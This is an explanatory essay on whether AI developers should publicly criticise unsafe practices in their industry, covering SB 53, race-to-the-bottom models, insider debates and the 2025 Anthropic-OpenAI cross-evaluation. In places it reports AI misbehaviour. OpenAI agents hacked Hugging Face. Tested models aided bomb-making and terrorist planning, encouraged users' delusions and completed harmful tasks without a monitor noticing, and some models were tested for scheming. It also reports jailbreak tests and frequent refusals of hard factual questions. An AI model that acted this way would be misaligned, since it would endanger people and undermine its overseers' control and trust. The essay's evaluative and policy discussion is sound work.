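# Should AI developers be made to speak out against unsafe practices in their own industry?

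## What would it mean to make AI developers speak out?

In the debate over AI safety, speaking out means that a person or company in the AI industry publicly criticises one of the industry's safety practices. People who build AI systems are often the first to notice that a company is releasing one carelessly. Whether anyone should make them say so is partly a question of professional manners and partly one of law.

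Suppose a researcher at one AI company tries a rival's new model and finds that the rival has published no safety tests. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, normally release each model with a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it for danger and what safeguards it added. Without one, the researcher cannot tell whether the rival skipped the tests, ran them badly, or ran them well and kept the results to itself. She could let it pass, ask a friend at the rival, write to a regulator or complain in public. Samuel Marks of Anthropic complained in public in July 2025, calling it "reckless" that Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

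### Who speaks, about whom and to whom

The speaker may be a company issuing a statement or an insider, meaning an executive, a current employee or a former one. Insiders of each kind spoke up in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Business Day's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety* reported in the same week that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI firms to coordinate slowdowns where needed. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside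 the two companies told the reporter Madison Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), also reports that employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

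People often confuse criticising one's employer with criticising another company. An employee who criticises her employer can draw on what she has seen inside, but the people she criticises set her pay and can dismiss her. Peer criticism, which is speaking out about another company, usually rests on much less evidence, such as what the rival has published and how its model behaves when outsiders try it. Marks could see that xAI had published no card, but he could not see which tests it had run. The peer critic also risks less, since the rival does not employ her, and her own employer may profit from the rival's embarrassment. Listeners therefore have reason to discount what she says, even when she is right.

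Whistleblowing is narrower than either. A whistleblower tells a regulator or the public about wrongdoing or danger she knows of from inside an organisation. Coxon's posts are hard to classify because he criticised two companies, both of which he had worked at, and his complaint was mostly about the race between them rather than a hidden fact. Pachocki's call was about the whole industry, including his own employer, and that is probably the easiest kind of criticism for an executive to make.

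The audience matters too. A warning to colleagues is easy to give but may never leave the company. A regulator with enough power can act on a report without publishing it. *SB 53*, California's September 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a state office to take reports of critical safety incidents from developers or any member of the public, so in principle a rival's researcher could also report one. The public has no such powers, but it includes customers, recruits and legislators. Business Day reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

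### Four strengths of "made to"

A person can be made to speak in a weak sense or a strong one. Four versions come up in arguments about AI, and they differ in who enforces them and what silence costs:

- With a social expectation, colleagues and the public do the enforcing, and someone who keeps quiet loses some of their good opinion.
- A professional duty sits in a written code that a professional body enforces, and silence can cost a member a reprimand or the membership itself.
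- When a company makes its own commitment to speak, it polices itself, and silence costs it credibility with whoever remembers the promise.
- Behind a legal obligation stand regulators and courts, and silence can cost a fine or worse.

OpenAI was an early example of a company binding itself, though to an action rather than to speech. It promised in 2018 that if another safety-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first (roughly, a machine able to do most intellectual work that people do), OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. But a company can later weaken its own promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew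 more powerful.

SB 53 is an example of the legal kind. It requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But the duty falls on companies and concerns their own models. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents may disclose dangers without retaliation. The law protects them if they speak but doesn't require them to. Our researcher with the rival's undocumented model would not violate these provisions by keeping quiet.

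### Norms, rules and how they combine

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval, blame or exclusion rather than law. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as informal social rules that mark what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. A norm can therefore forbid criticism of colleagues as easily as require it. Enforcing a norm means penalizing those who break it socially, professionally or commercially, such as by rebuking them in public, withdrawing an invitation or taking business elsewhere.

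The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. People can be badly wrong about what others think. In one study described in the entry, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. AI researchers could be in a similar position, each ready to applaud a colleague who speaks out but fairly sure that the others would not. If so, a few people speaking first might shift the expectation quickly. But their colleagues may really disapprove, and then no such shift would happen. According to the entry, there is also no simple way to change a norm on purpose, as there is with a law.

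Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself. Regulation means rules that a state makes and can enforce with penalties. Writers on the subject treat the two as compatible. Cetina-Presuel places self-regulation on a continuum from purely voluntary measures to co-regulation, in which private and public bodies share the work. A government can also push firms to write internal rules, a strategy that Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, calls "regulation of self-regulation".

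The system card shows how a practice can move along that line. In July 2023, at a White House meeting, several leading AI companies promised to publish reports on major new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI joined other developers in making more voluntary commitments, including openness about risk assessments (both dates are from Nolan). SB 53 then turned part of the custom into law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), every frontier developer must now publish a "transparency report" on its models. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must include the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Releasing a model with no safety report broke a norm and arguably a promise in the summer of 2025, but a large frontier developer that did so today would break California law.

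The same reports must disclose any role that third-party evaluators played. These are outside bodies that get access to a company's models or records to judge the models' safety. After OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in two such evaluators, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. NPR reports that the investigations found the attack to be larger and more severe than the first accounts suggested. Evaluators matter to the question of speaking out because they don't work for the company but can see things that researchers at rival companies cannot.

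### Why competition tempts companies to cut safety work

None of this would be very pressing if each company had good reason to be careful anyway. The standard explanation of why it may not came from inside OpenAI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the fact that safety takes time and money. A careful company has to test its systems, study their likely effects and sometimes delay or abandon a product. If coming first is more profitable than coming second, a company can get ahead by doing less of this work. Its rivals then fall behind and have a reason to do less too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier products. This is usually called a race to the bottom. It is a collective action problem, because everyone would do better if all were careful, but each company expects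 to gain by being less careful.

Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers have together raised safety standards in older industries. They expected those forces to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators know less than the companies do.

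The paper puts the choice into a small formula. Imagine two companies, each of which can take care or cut corners. For the first company, let *a* be the payoff if both take care, *b* if it takes care while the other cuts corners, *c* if it cuts corners while the other takes care, and *d* if both cut corners. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other taking care. Then care is the better bet when

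*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Suppose that matching a careful rival beats undercutting it (*a* > *c*), but that being the only careful company is worse than joining in the carelessness (*b* < *d*). The inequality then rearranges to a threshold of trust:

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

A company with less confidence in its rival than that will cut corners, even if it would like everyone to be careful. If a company gains more by undercutting a careful rival than by matching it, and also does better by being careless when its rival is careless, no amount of trust is enough and something has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues identify five changes that make care more likely: more trust (*p*), a bigger shared gain from care (*a*), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher *b*), a smaller prize for undercutting (*c*) and a worse outcome when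 everyone is careless (*d*).

Criticism is one of the "social incentives" that the paper considers alongside economic and legal ones. A public rebuke that drives customers or recruits away from a careless company lowers *c* in the formula, and it also lowers *d* if critics go after everyone who cuts corners. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, recommends that people in the field "reproach failures" to develop systems safely, and it mentions reporting violations of safety standards as a way to discourage them. OpenAI was therefore publicly recommending something close to peer criticism. It asked companies to take proper precautions while they continued to compete.

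However, the longer paper also warns that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development can be self-fulfilling, because a company that hears only hostility from its rivals will expect less care from them, which lowers *p*. Speaking out also has its own collective action problem. The critic bears the burden while everybody shares the benefit, so each potential critic has a reason to leave the job to someone else (the free-rider problem).

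The model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, though its authors concede that companies which arrive later often do better. It also treats care as all or nothing and companies as seeking only profit, which its authors did not find plausible. Still, events have fitted the general picture reasonably well. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, from January 2023, described how Google had reportedly declared a "code red" to ship AI products faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and how a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, had overtaken OpenAI's image generator with far fewer limits on use. According to unnamed sources whose account Mint relays, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might consider slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other developers, but that some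 of them might not agree. His doubt about the other developers concerns *p* in the model.

### Immediate harms and feared catastrophes

People who call for AI developers to speak out are worried about different dangers. Bagiński and Buteau address researchers who joined AI companies in order to reduce the risk of human extinction, and want them to say publicly that the present race is unacceptable and that a ban on artificial general intelligence would be better. In September 2026, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the milder request that AI makers be more open about the technology's risks. Boaz Barak of OpenAI raised a more everyday concern. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he objected to the "companion mode" of xAI's chatbot because he thought it would amplify emotional dependence.

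Barak's complaint is about an immediate harm, which a product already on sale can do to its users or the people around them. Immediate harms also include misinformation, bias, harassment, loss of privacy and fraud. Coxon's complaint is about a catastrophe that has not happened, in which people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on how they handle both, but critics need different evidence for each. A critic of an immediate harm can point to the product and to people it has hurt, and the company can often fix the fault. A critic who fears a catastrophe has to argue from test results, smaller incidents and expectations about future models, and the remedy may be to stop building them.

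Listeners also have different reasons to doubt different warnings. AI companies have themselves talked up the threat to humanity, and sceptics have seen this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon felt he had to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt", Business Day reports. A researcher who complains that a rival's chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it is unlikely to face that suspicion, but listeners may well doubt her because she works for a competitor.

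## What rules govern criticism among AI developers now?

The written rules a critic faces depend on whom she criticises. Her own employer can enforce its confidentiality rules against her, while a rival can refuse her the access she needs to test its model properly. Critics also seem to follow some unwritten conventions, which are harder to identify.

### Written rules about secrets and access

Confidentiality rules matter most to employees. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. A spokesperson said they were fired for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni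 wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was still committed to working with outside assessors.

Both explanations of the firings could be true, since a message to an evaluator may well contain sensitive information. The spokesperson described a rule about handling information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals no secrets. An employee could presumably call OpenAI careless in general terms without breaking the rule. But criticism is most useful to outsiders when it is specific, such as which test the company skipped or what a test found, and a company is likely to consider those details sensitive.

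A developer that wants to do more than read a rival's publications before criticizing it has to use the rival's model, under terms of service the rival sets. In 2025, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to its Claude models for violating its terms, according to SQ Magazine. One commercial reason to limit access is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that anyone who can send a model enough questions to test it is also collecting outputs that could be used to distill it. A company can therefore have a legitimate reason to keep competitors out, even though this excludes some of the people best able to find its mistakes.

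Competition law also constrains AI developers, though probably more when they act jointly than when they criticize each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed. Paying subscribers responded with an antitrust class action on 20 September, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Amodei himself had worried that cooperation between leading companies might break antitrust law. One company rebuking another is hardly collusion, but an agreement among several companies on how to punish a careless one might look more like collusion.

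### Conventions that critics seem to follow

The unwritten rules have to be inferred from a few cases, mainly the complaints that Marks and Barak made about xAI in 2025 and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models that summer. These cases involve a small number of people, and other critics may act differently.

Marks and Barak both criticised xAI under their own names while working for its competitors. Readers knew who employed them and could discount the criticism accordingly. This openness also protects the critic, because an anonymous complaint would look like sabotage if someone traced it to a competitor.

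The critics also relied on facts that outsiders could check. This discourages false claims, but it can penalise openness, since a company that publishes a long, frank safety report gives its critics more to quote than one that publishes a short, vague one. Marks avoided that problem by objecting to the lack of a report.

His complaint was easier to defend because he only had to show that xAI had departed from common practice, not that Grok 4 was dangerous. But common practice may itself be poor, and appealing to it does not help if every company lowers its standards together. The Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies have weakened key commitments suggests this could happen.

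The remaining conventions are that critics admit their own company's faults and speak as individuals. When an employee posts a complaint in her own name, her company doesn't have to defend what she wrote, and she takes the risk of being wrong. In August 2025, however, two companies criticised each other officially.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A parallel report by OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison, and both published their results on 27 August.

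The testers used the API, the interface through which software developers send requests to a model, rather than products such as ChatGPT, which add further instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models, because they would have interfered with the tests. A model that gave dangerous advice in the tests might therefore be harder to misuse in practice.

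The companies exchanged results before publishing them, which Bowman and colleagues say was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. That seems sensible, because testers who misconfigure an unfamiliar model can easily mistake their own error for the model's. But critics may also be gentler if they know that the company they are criticizing will see the findings first.

Anthropic mainly had a version of Claude play a user and try to draw each model into bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, almost always with no indication of which model was being tested. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They put more trust in clear differences between models.

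They found none of the models from either company to be egregiously misaligned, meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests. The models gave advice on tasks such as making improvised bombs and planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults, but it usually cooperated less fully and needed a more elaborate excuse.

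OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models, or better, on most of the tests. The report's opening summary describes both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models overall, but the detailed findings list o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures.

Bowman and colleagues were also fairly frank about Claude. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging simulated users who seemed to be having delusions. In a test of whether models could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to its own testing tools, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns and so may have hurt the performance of OpenAI's reasoning models.

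OpenAI's tests of Claude also gave mixed results. Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. For example, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores when told to protect a password. The Claude models were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When they couldn't search the web, the Claude models declined to answer hard factual questions as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did poorly.

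This is much better evidence than an outsider can usually get, because the testers could run large numbers of conversations with some filters lowered. Some of their findings also favoured the competitor. Anthropic's praise for o3 makes its criticism of GPT-4.1 more believable, since a company that only wanted to embarrass OpenAI would probably have left the praise out.

Still, neither set of results can reliably rank the models, and both companies warn against precise comparisons. Each company chose its own tests and mostly used testing tools built for its own models. In some of Anthropic's tests, this caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI wrote one of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which probably made Claude look better.

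The timing also made the criticism easier to accept, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic criticized the other's newest model. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by late August, and its report repeatedly cites improvements in that model. Anthropic similarly reported progress on misuse and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in Claude Opus 4.1.

The tone was very different from that of the complaints about xAI. The people thanked for comments on Anthropic's report include Marks, who had called xAI's behaviour reckless only a month earlier. OpenAI ended the summary of its findings by calling it critical that AI labs "continue to hold each other accountable". In 2019 it had urged people in the field to reproach failures, and this exercise was a courteous way of doing that. But this kind of exercise depends on consent, so it can't reach a company that refuses to take part, which may be the one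 that most needs testing.

### Has it happened again?

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of the company's safety work, because such tests take a lot of organising and often require expertise in someone else's models. They thought releasing test materials for others to use would be easier to scale up.

OpenAI and Anthropic considered a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). SBS, citing that report, writes that lawyers and staff at both companies worked earlier in the year on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in each other's models. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The proposed agreement excluded unreleased models, according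 to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

That exclusion would have left a large gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so testing under these terms would not have covered it. With some luck, Anthropic might have found a similar tendency in an earlier public model.

It isn't clear what became of the deal. SBS reports that a person familiar with the talks was uncertain whether the companies had concluded it before the July attack, and that both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan reports that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but his source is a summary on The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, so his is the weakest of the three accounts. The three accounts include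 no results from a second round.

Ehsan suggests two reasons why such deals are hard to make. The first is that testing shows a competitor where a model fails, which harms the company immediately, while the safety benefit is spread widely. The second is that testing creates a written record. Musk, who proposed in September 2026 that rival labs should test each other's models before release, said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan infers that a company that agrees to testing takes on a legal risk its competitors avoid, and that cross-testing therefore almost certainly can't remain voluntary.

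The 2025 exercise is at least one example of voluntary testing, but it involved models already on sale. Musk was talking about warnings before a release, when a company can still delay it. His point about liability also supports testing. If a rival's written warning could later be used in court, a company would have a strong reason to take it seriously, which most public criticism doesn't provide.

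Some cooperation has continued in other forms. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs, and that Apollo will see some unreleased models. A competitor testing through an API would get none of this access. But these evaluators have contracts with OpenAI, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

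### When criticism or praise helps the speaker's business

In the 2025 exercise, each of the two companies let the other examine its models, so listeners had less reason to suspect a commercial motive than they do when a company criticises a rival without accepting scrutiny in return.

Developers' praise for one another needs similar care. After Amodei published his essay in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all endorsed it in public, and critics called the informal agreement a cartel. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* contrasts these endorsements with the first eight days of October, when Anthropic released a cheaper Claude model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace agent. Those releases may have been safe, and Amodei had asked companies to slow improvements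 in capability, not to stop selling products. But agreeing with him required little of the other chief executives, and if they also become reluctant to criticise one another, the public could know less.

### Does anyone reward sharp criticism?

Researchers may have little to gain from pointing out other people's mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that negative results and sharp critiques in mainstream AI research are "nominally welcomed but weakly rewarded". He thinks this leads to polite deference and groupthink. If he is right, a young researcher who spends months checking someone else's safety claim can expect thanks, but probably less career benefit than from a new result of her own.

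This is plausible, but Navaie's evidence for it is thin. He cites three earlier works to support it, and his own pilot study doesn't measure what happens to critics. For the pilot, he alone coded ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%.

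The pilot fits the pattern among the companies, which seem to find it easier to admit their own faults than to have someone else look for them. But it doesn't show why outside checks are rare. It might be because nobody rewards them, because they are expensive, or because the necessary models and data are secret. The pilot also concerns research papers, and different pressures may affect a company's decision to release a product.

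Navaie wants an independent group to automatically review major safety claims, assuming each claim is wrong and trying to disprove it. He also suggests bounties for replicating results and career credit for finding flaws. These ideas could give people more reason to criticize published claims, but they would do less about a company that publishes no safety results.

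## Should insiders criticise unsafe practices in public?

If AI researchers gain little by finding fault with other people's work, most will need some other reason to do it in public. Several writers on AI safety think insiders have a moral reason. These writers mostly want insiders to warn about the whole race to build more powerful AI, and not all of their arguments apply to narrower complaints, such as one about a missing system card.

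### The case for speaking

In 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau asked worried researchers at AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer a ban to the current race. These researchers wouldn't have to resign. An employee can say that she will help her company win as long as there is a race, but would rather every company were stopped at once. Bagiński and Buteau think this is more loyal than nagging one's employer to accept burdens that its rivals don't share.

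Their main reason is that public statements by insiders would give companies and governments some evidence that others want to stop too. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will go after rabbits even if everyone would rather share a stag. In the formula from Askell and colleagues, public statements would raise *p*, the probability a company assigns to its rival taking care.

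This works only if a company does better by matching a careful rival than by undercutting it. Axios' July 2026 article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* instead compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. In that case, insiders' statements could help only indirectly, by building support for enforced rules.

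Bagiński and Buteau also worry that a researcher who works inside a company for years may slowly adopt its outlook, and they think this is nearly certain if she never states her own view in public. Her silence also helps hide colleagues who took the job for the salary and only claim to care about safety. They therefore want people who share their concerns to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't.

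Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, cares as much about how people speak as about whether they do. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people should say what they believe "loudly and often", and without embarrassment, because listeners will treat a belief as shameful if they sense that the speaker is ashamed of it. When readers debated Bagiński and Buteau's appeal, Soares added that many insiders call the risk serious but few ask governments to stop every company, including their own. He said that elected officials notice this omission and may conclude that the insiders don't really mean what they say.

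The case for public criticism rests on three premises: insiders know more than outsiders, listeners believe people who speak against their own interest, and insiders who keep quiet make their companies look respectable.

In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as The Hill reported. They appealed to their inside knowledge, and they were surely right that employees can see things outsiders can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that people at the big AI companies are already working with models the public hasn't seen.

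The premise about speaking against one's interest is weaker. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026), which made it hard to accuse him of advertising Google's products. But Evan Hubinger was still leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team when he publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Admitting that your company has no plan seems to go against your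 own interest, but listeners who expect hype may not see it that way.

Soares relies heavily on the premise about respectability. He thinks companies use safety research as a main excuse for continuing the race, so the silent approval of safety researchers matters a lot to them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that losing it would matter so much. Companies need a lot of similar research just to make their products follow instructions. If every worried researcher quit, Nanda argues, a company could still point policymakers to that work and call it safety.

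### Should working in AI be shameful?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants to go much further than Bagiński and Buteau. He thinks concerned people should ostracise those who lead, fund, staff and defend the AI industry, and call them reckless and evil. He includes people who do safety work at the companies, because he regards that work as public relations.

Miller argues that parents denounce anyone they believe is endangering their children. If campaigners say that AI companies are putting everyone's children at risk but stay on friendly terms with the people responsible, he expects the public to conclude that the campaigners don't believe their own warnings. He suspects that many campaigners hold back because AI researchers are their friends and housemates. He would eventually offer ostracised AI workers a way back if they blew the whistle on their former employers and joined the fight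 against superintelligence.

One critic was willing to call the work evil but not everyone who does it, arguing that labelling a researcher evil makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually and for the two sides to negotiate. Another pointed out that such a label is hard to take back if it turns out to be wrong. Miller replied that AI safety advocates had tried friendly persuasion for a decade, including by taking jobs inside the companies, and that none of it had worked. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people he wanted to shame, predicted that shaming wouldn't work either. This researcher had taken the job because the risks seemed serious, and found no reason in the discussion to engage with people who held such views.

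Nobody in this exchange had much evidence about what shaming would do. But Miller's plan seems badly suited to getting insiders to talk. Bagiński and Buteau would think better of an employee who spoke out, which gives her a reason to do it. Miller would condemn her for as long as she kept the job, whatever she said. She could redeem herself only by leaving, and then she would no longer see what the company was doing. His plan might shrink the industry's workforce, if enough people cared about his opinion, but it would probably make those who stayed less willing to talk to outsiders.

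### Influence inside the company

Nanda also defended staying quiet in his reply to Bagiński and Buteau. He doesn't think governments are likely to adopt a ban or implement one well, so he would rather spend his effort on other policies. He expects that if he called for a ban, either nobody would notice or people at his company would be annoyed. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers, and then listen to them less when deciding how to build and release a model. He suspects that this already happened to some extent after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI.

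He would rather see worried employees write internal memos, circulate alarming examples and argue in company-wide chat channels. Decision-makers at the company will see these, but most of them don't follow a little-known researcher's public posts. Soares agreed that an honest attempt to change a company's culture from inside might do even more good than a public statement by such a researcher. But he thought researchers who give interviews mislead the public if they sound cheerful about their technical work and never mention that they think the race is crazy.

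Nanda conceded that this was a real drawback. He said that a large company lets employees speak to journalists or go on podcasts only if they are careful, and that its communications staff often demand the right to edit a podcast. He added that listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. Soares replied that if a company would withdraw that permission over a passing remark that the race is crazy, a worried researcher could probably do more good elsewhere.

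It is unclear how much employees risk by speaking out. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered feeling vaguely afraid to talk publicly while at OpenAI, even when they didn't much mind losing the job. In hindsight, they thought there was often nothing concrete to fear. An Anthropic employee who called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless said that expressing such views inside Anthropic had no particularly serious consequences, but didn't expect this to be true at other companies.

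Only people inside a company can see whether a researcher who avoids public criticism has changed a decision. Nanda may be right about his own influence, but a researcher who had achieved nothing could make the same claim and might well believe it. That gives outsiders some reason for the scepticism that Bagiński and Buteau recommend, though Nanda reasonably asked them to consider that he might simply disagree with them.

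Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had publicly objected to the companion mode of xAI's chatbot, disagreed and said he opposed a ban or a pause. But he supported his colleague Leo Gao, who had written that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seems really bad. Barak thought OpenAI and other companies needed a culture in which employees feel free to speak about such things. He considered his reasons for opposing a ban too complicated for a comment and hoped to write about them at length. Barak is therefore an insider who criticises the industry in public and defends his colleagues' right to do so, but does not secretly want a ban.

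One person who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development later thought it had been premature, arguing that early calls for a pause can sound like false alarms and use up political support that campaigners will need later. Buteau and Bagiński's side replied that an expert can say a coordinated stop would be better than the race without demanding one immediately. More than a thousand insiders made a similar distinction in the summer of 2026.

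### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They added that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

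The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

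The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn profiles, in which 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

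An impressive number of people from rival companies signed the statement, but they weren't taking much of a stand against their employers. They named no company and mentioned no incident, although OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Their anonymity suggests that many insiders feel exposed even when they say something their chief executive has endorsed, though some may have wanted to avoid harassment or publicity rather than trouble at work.

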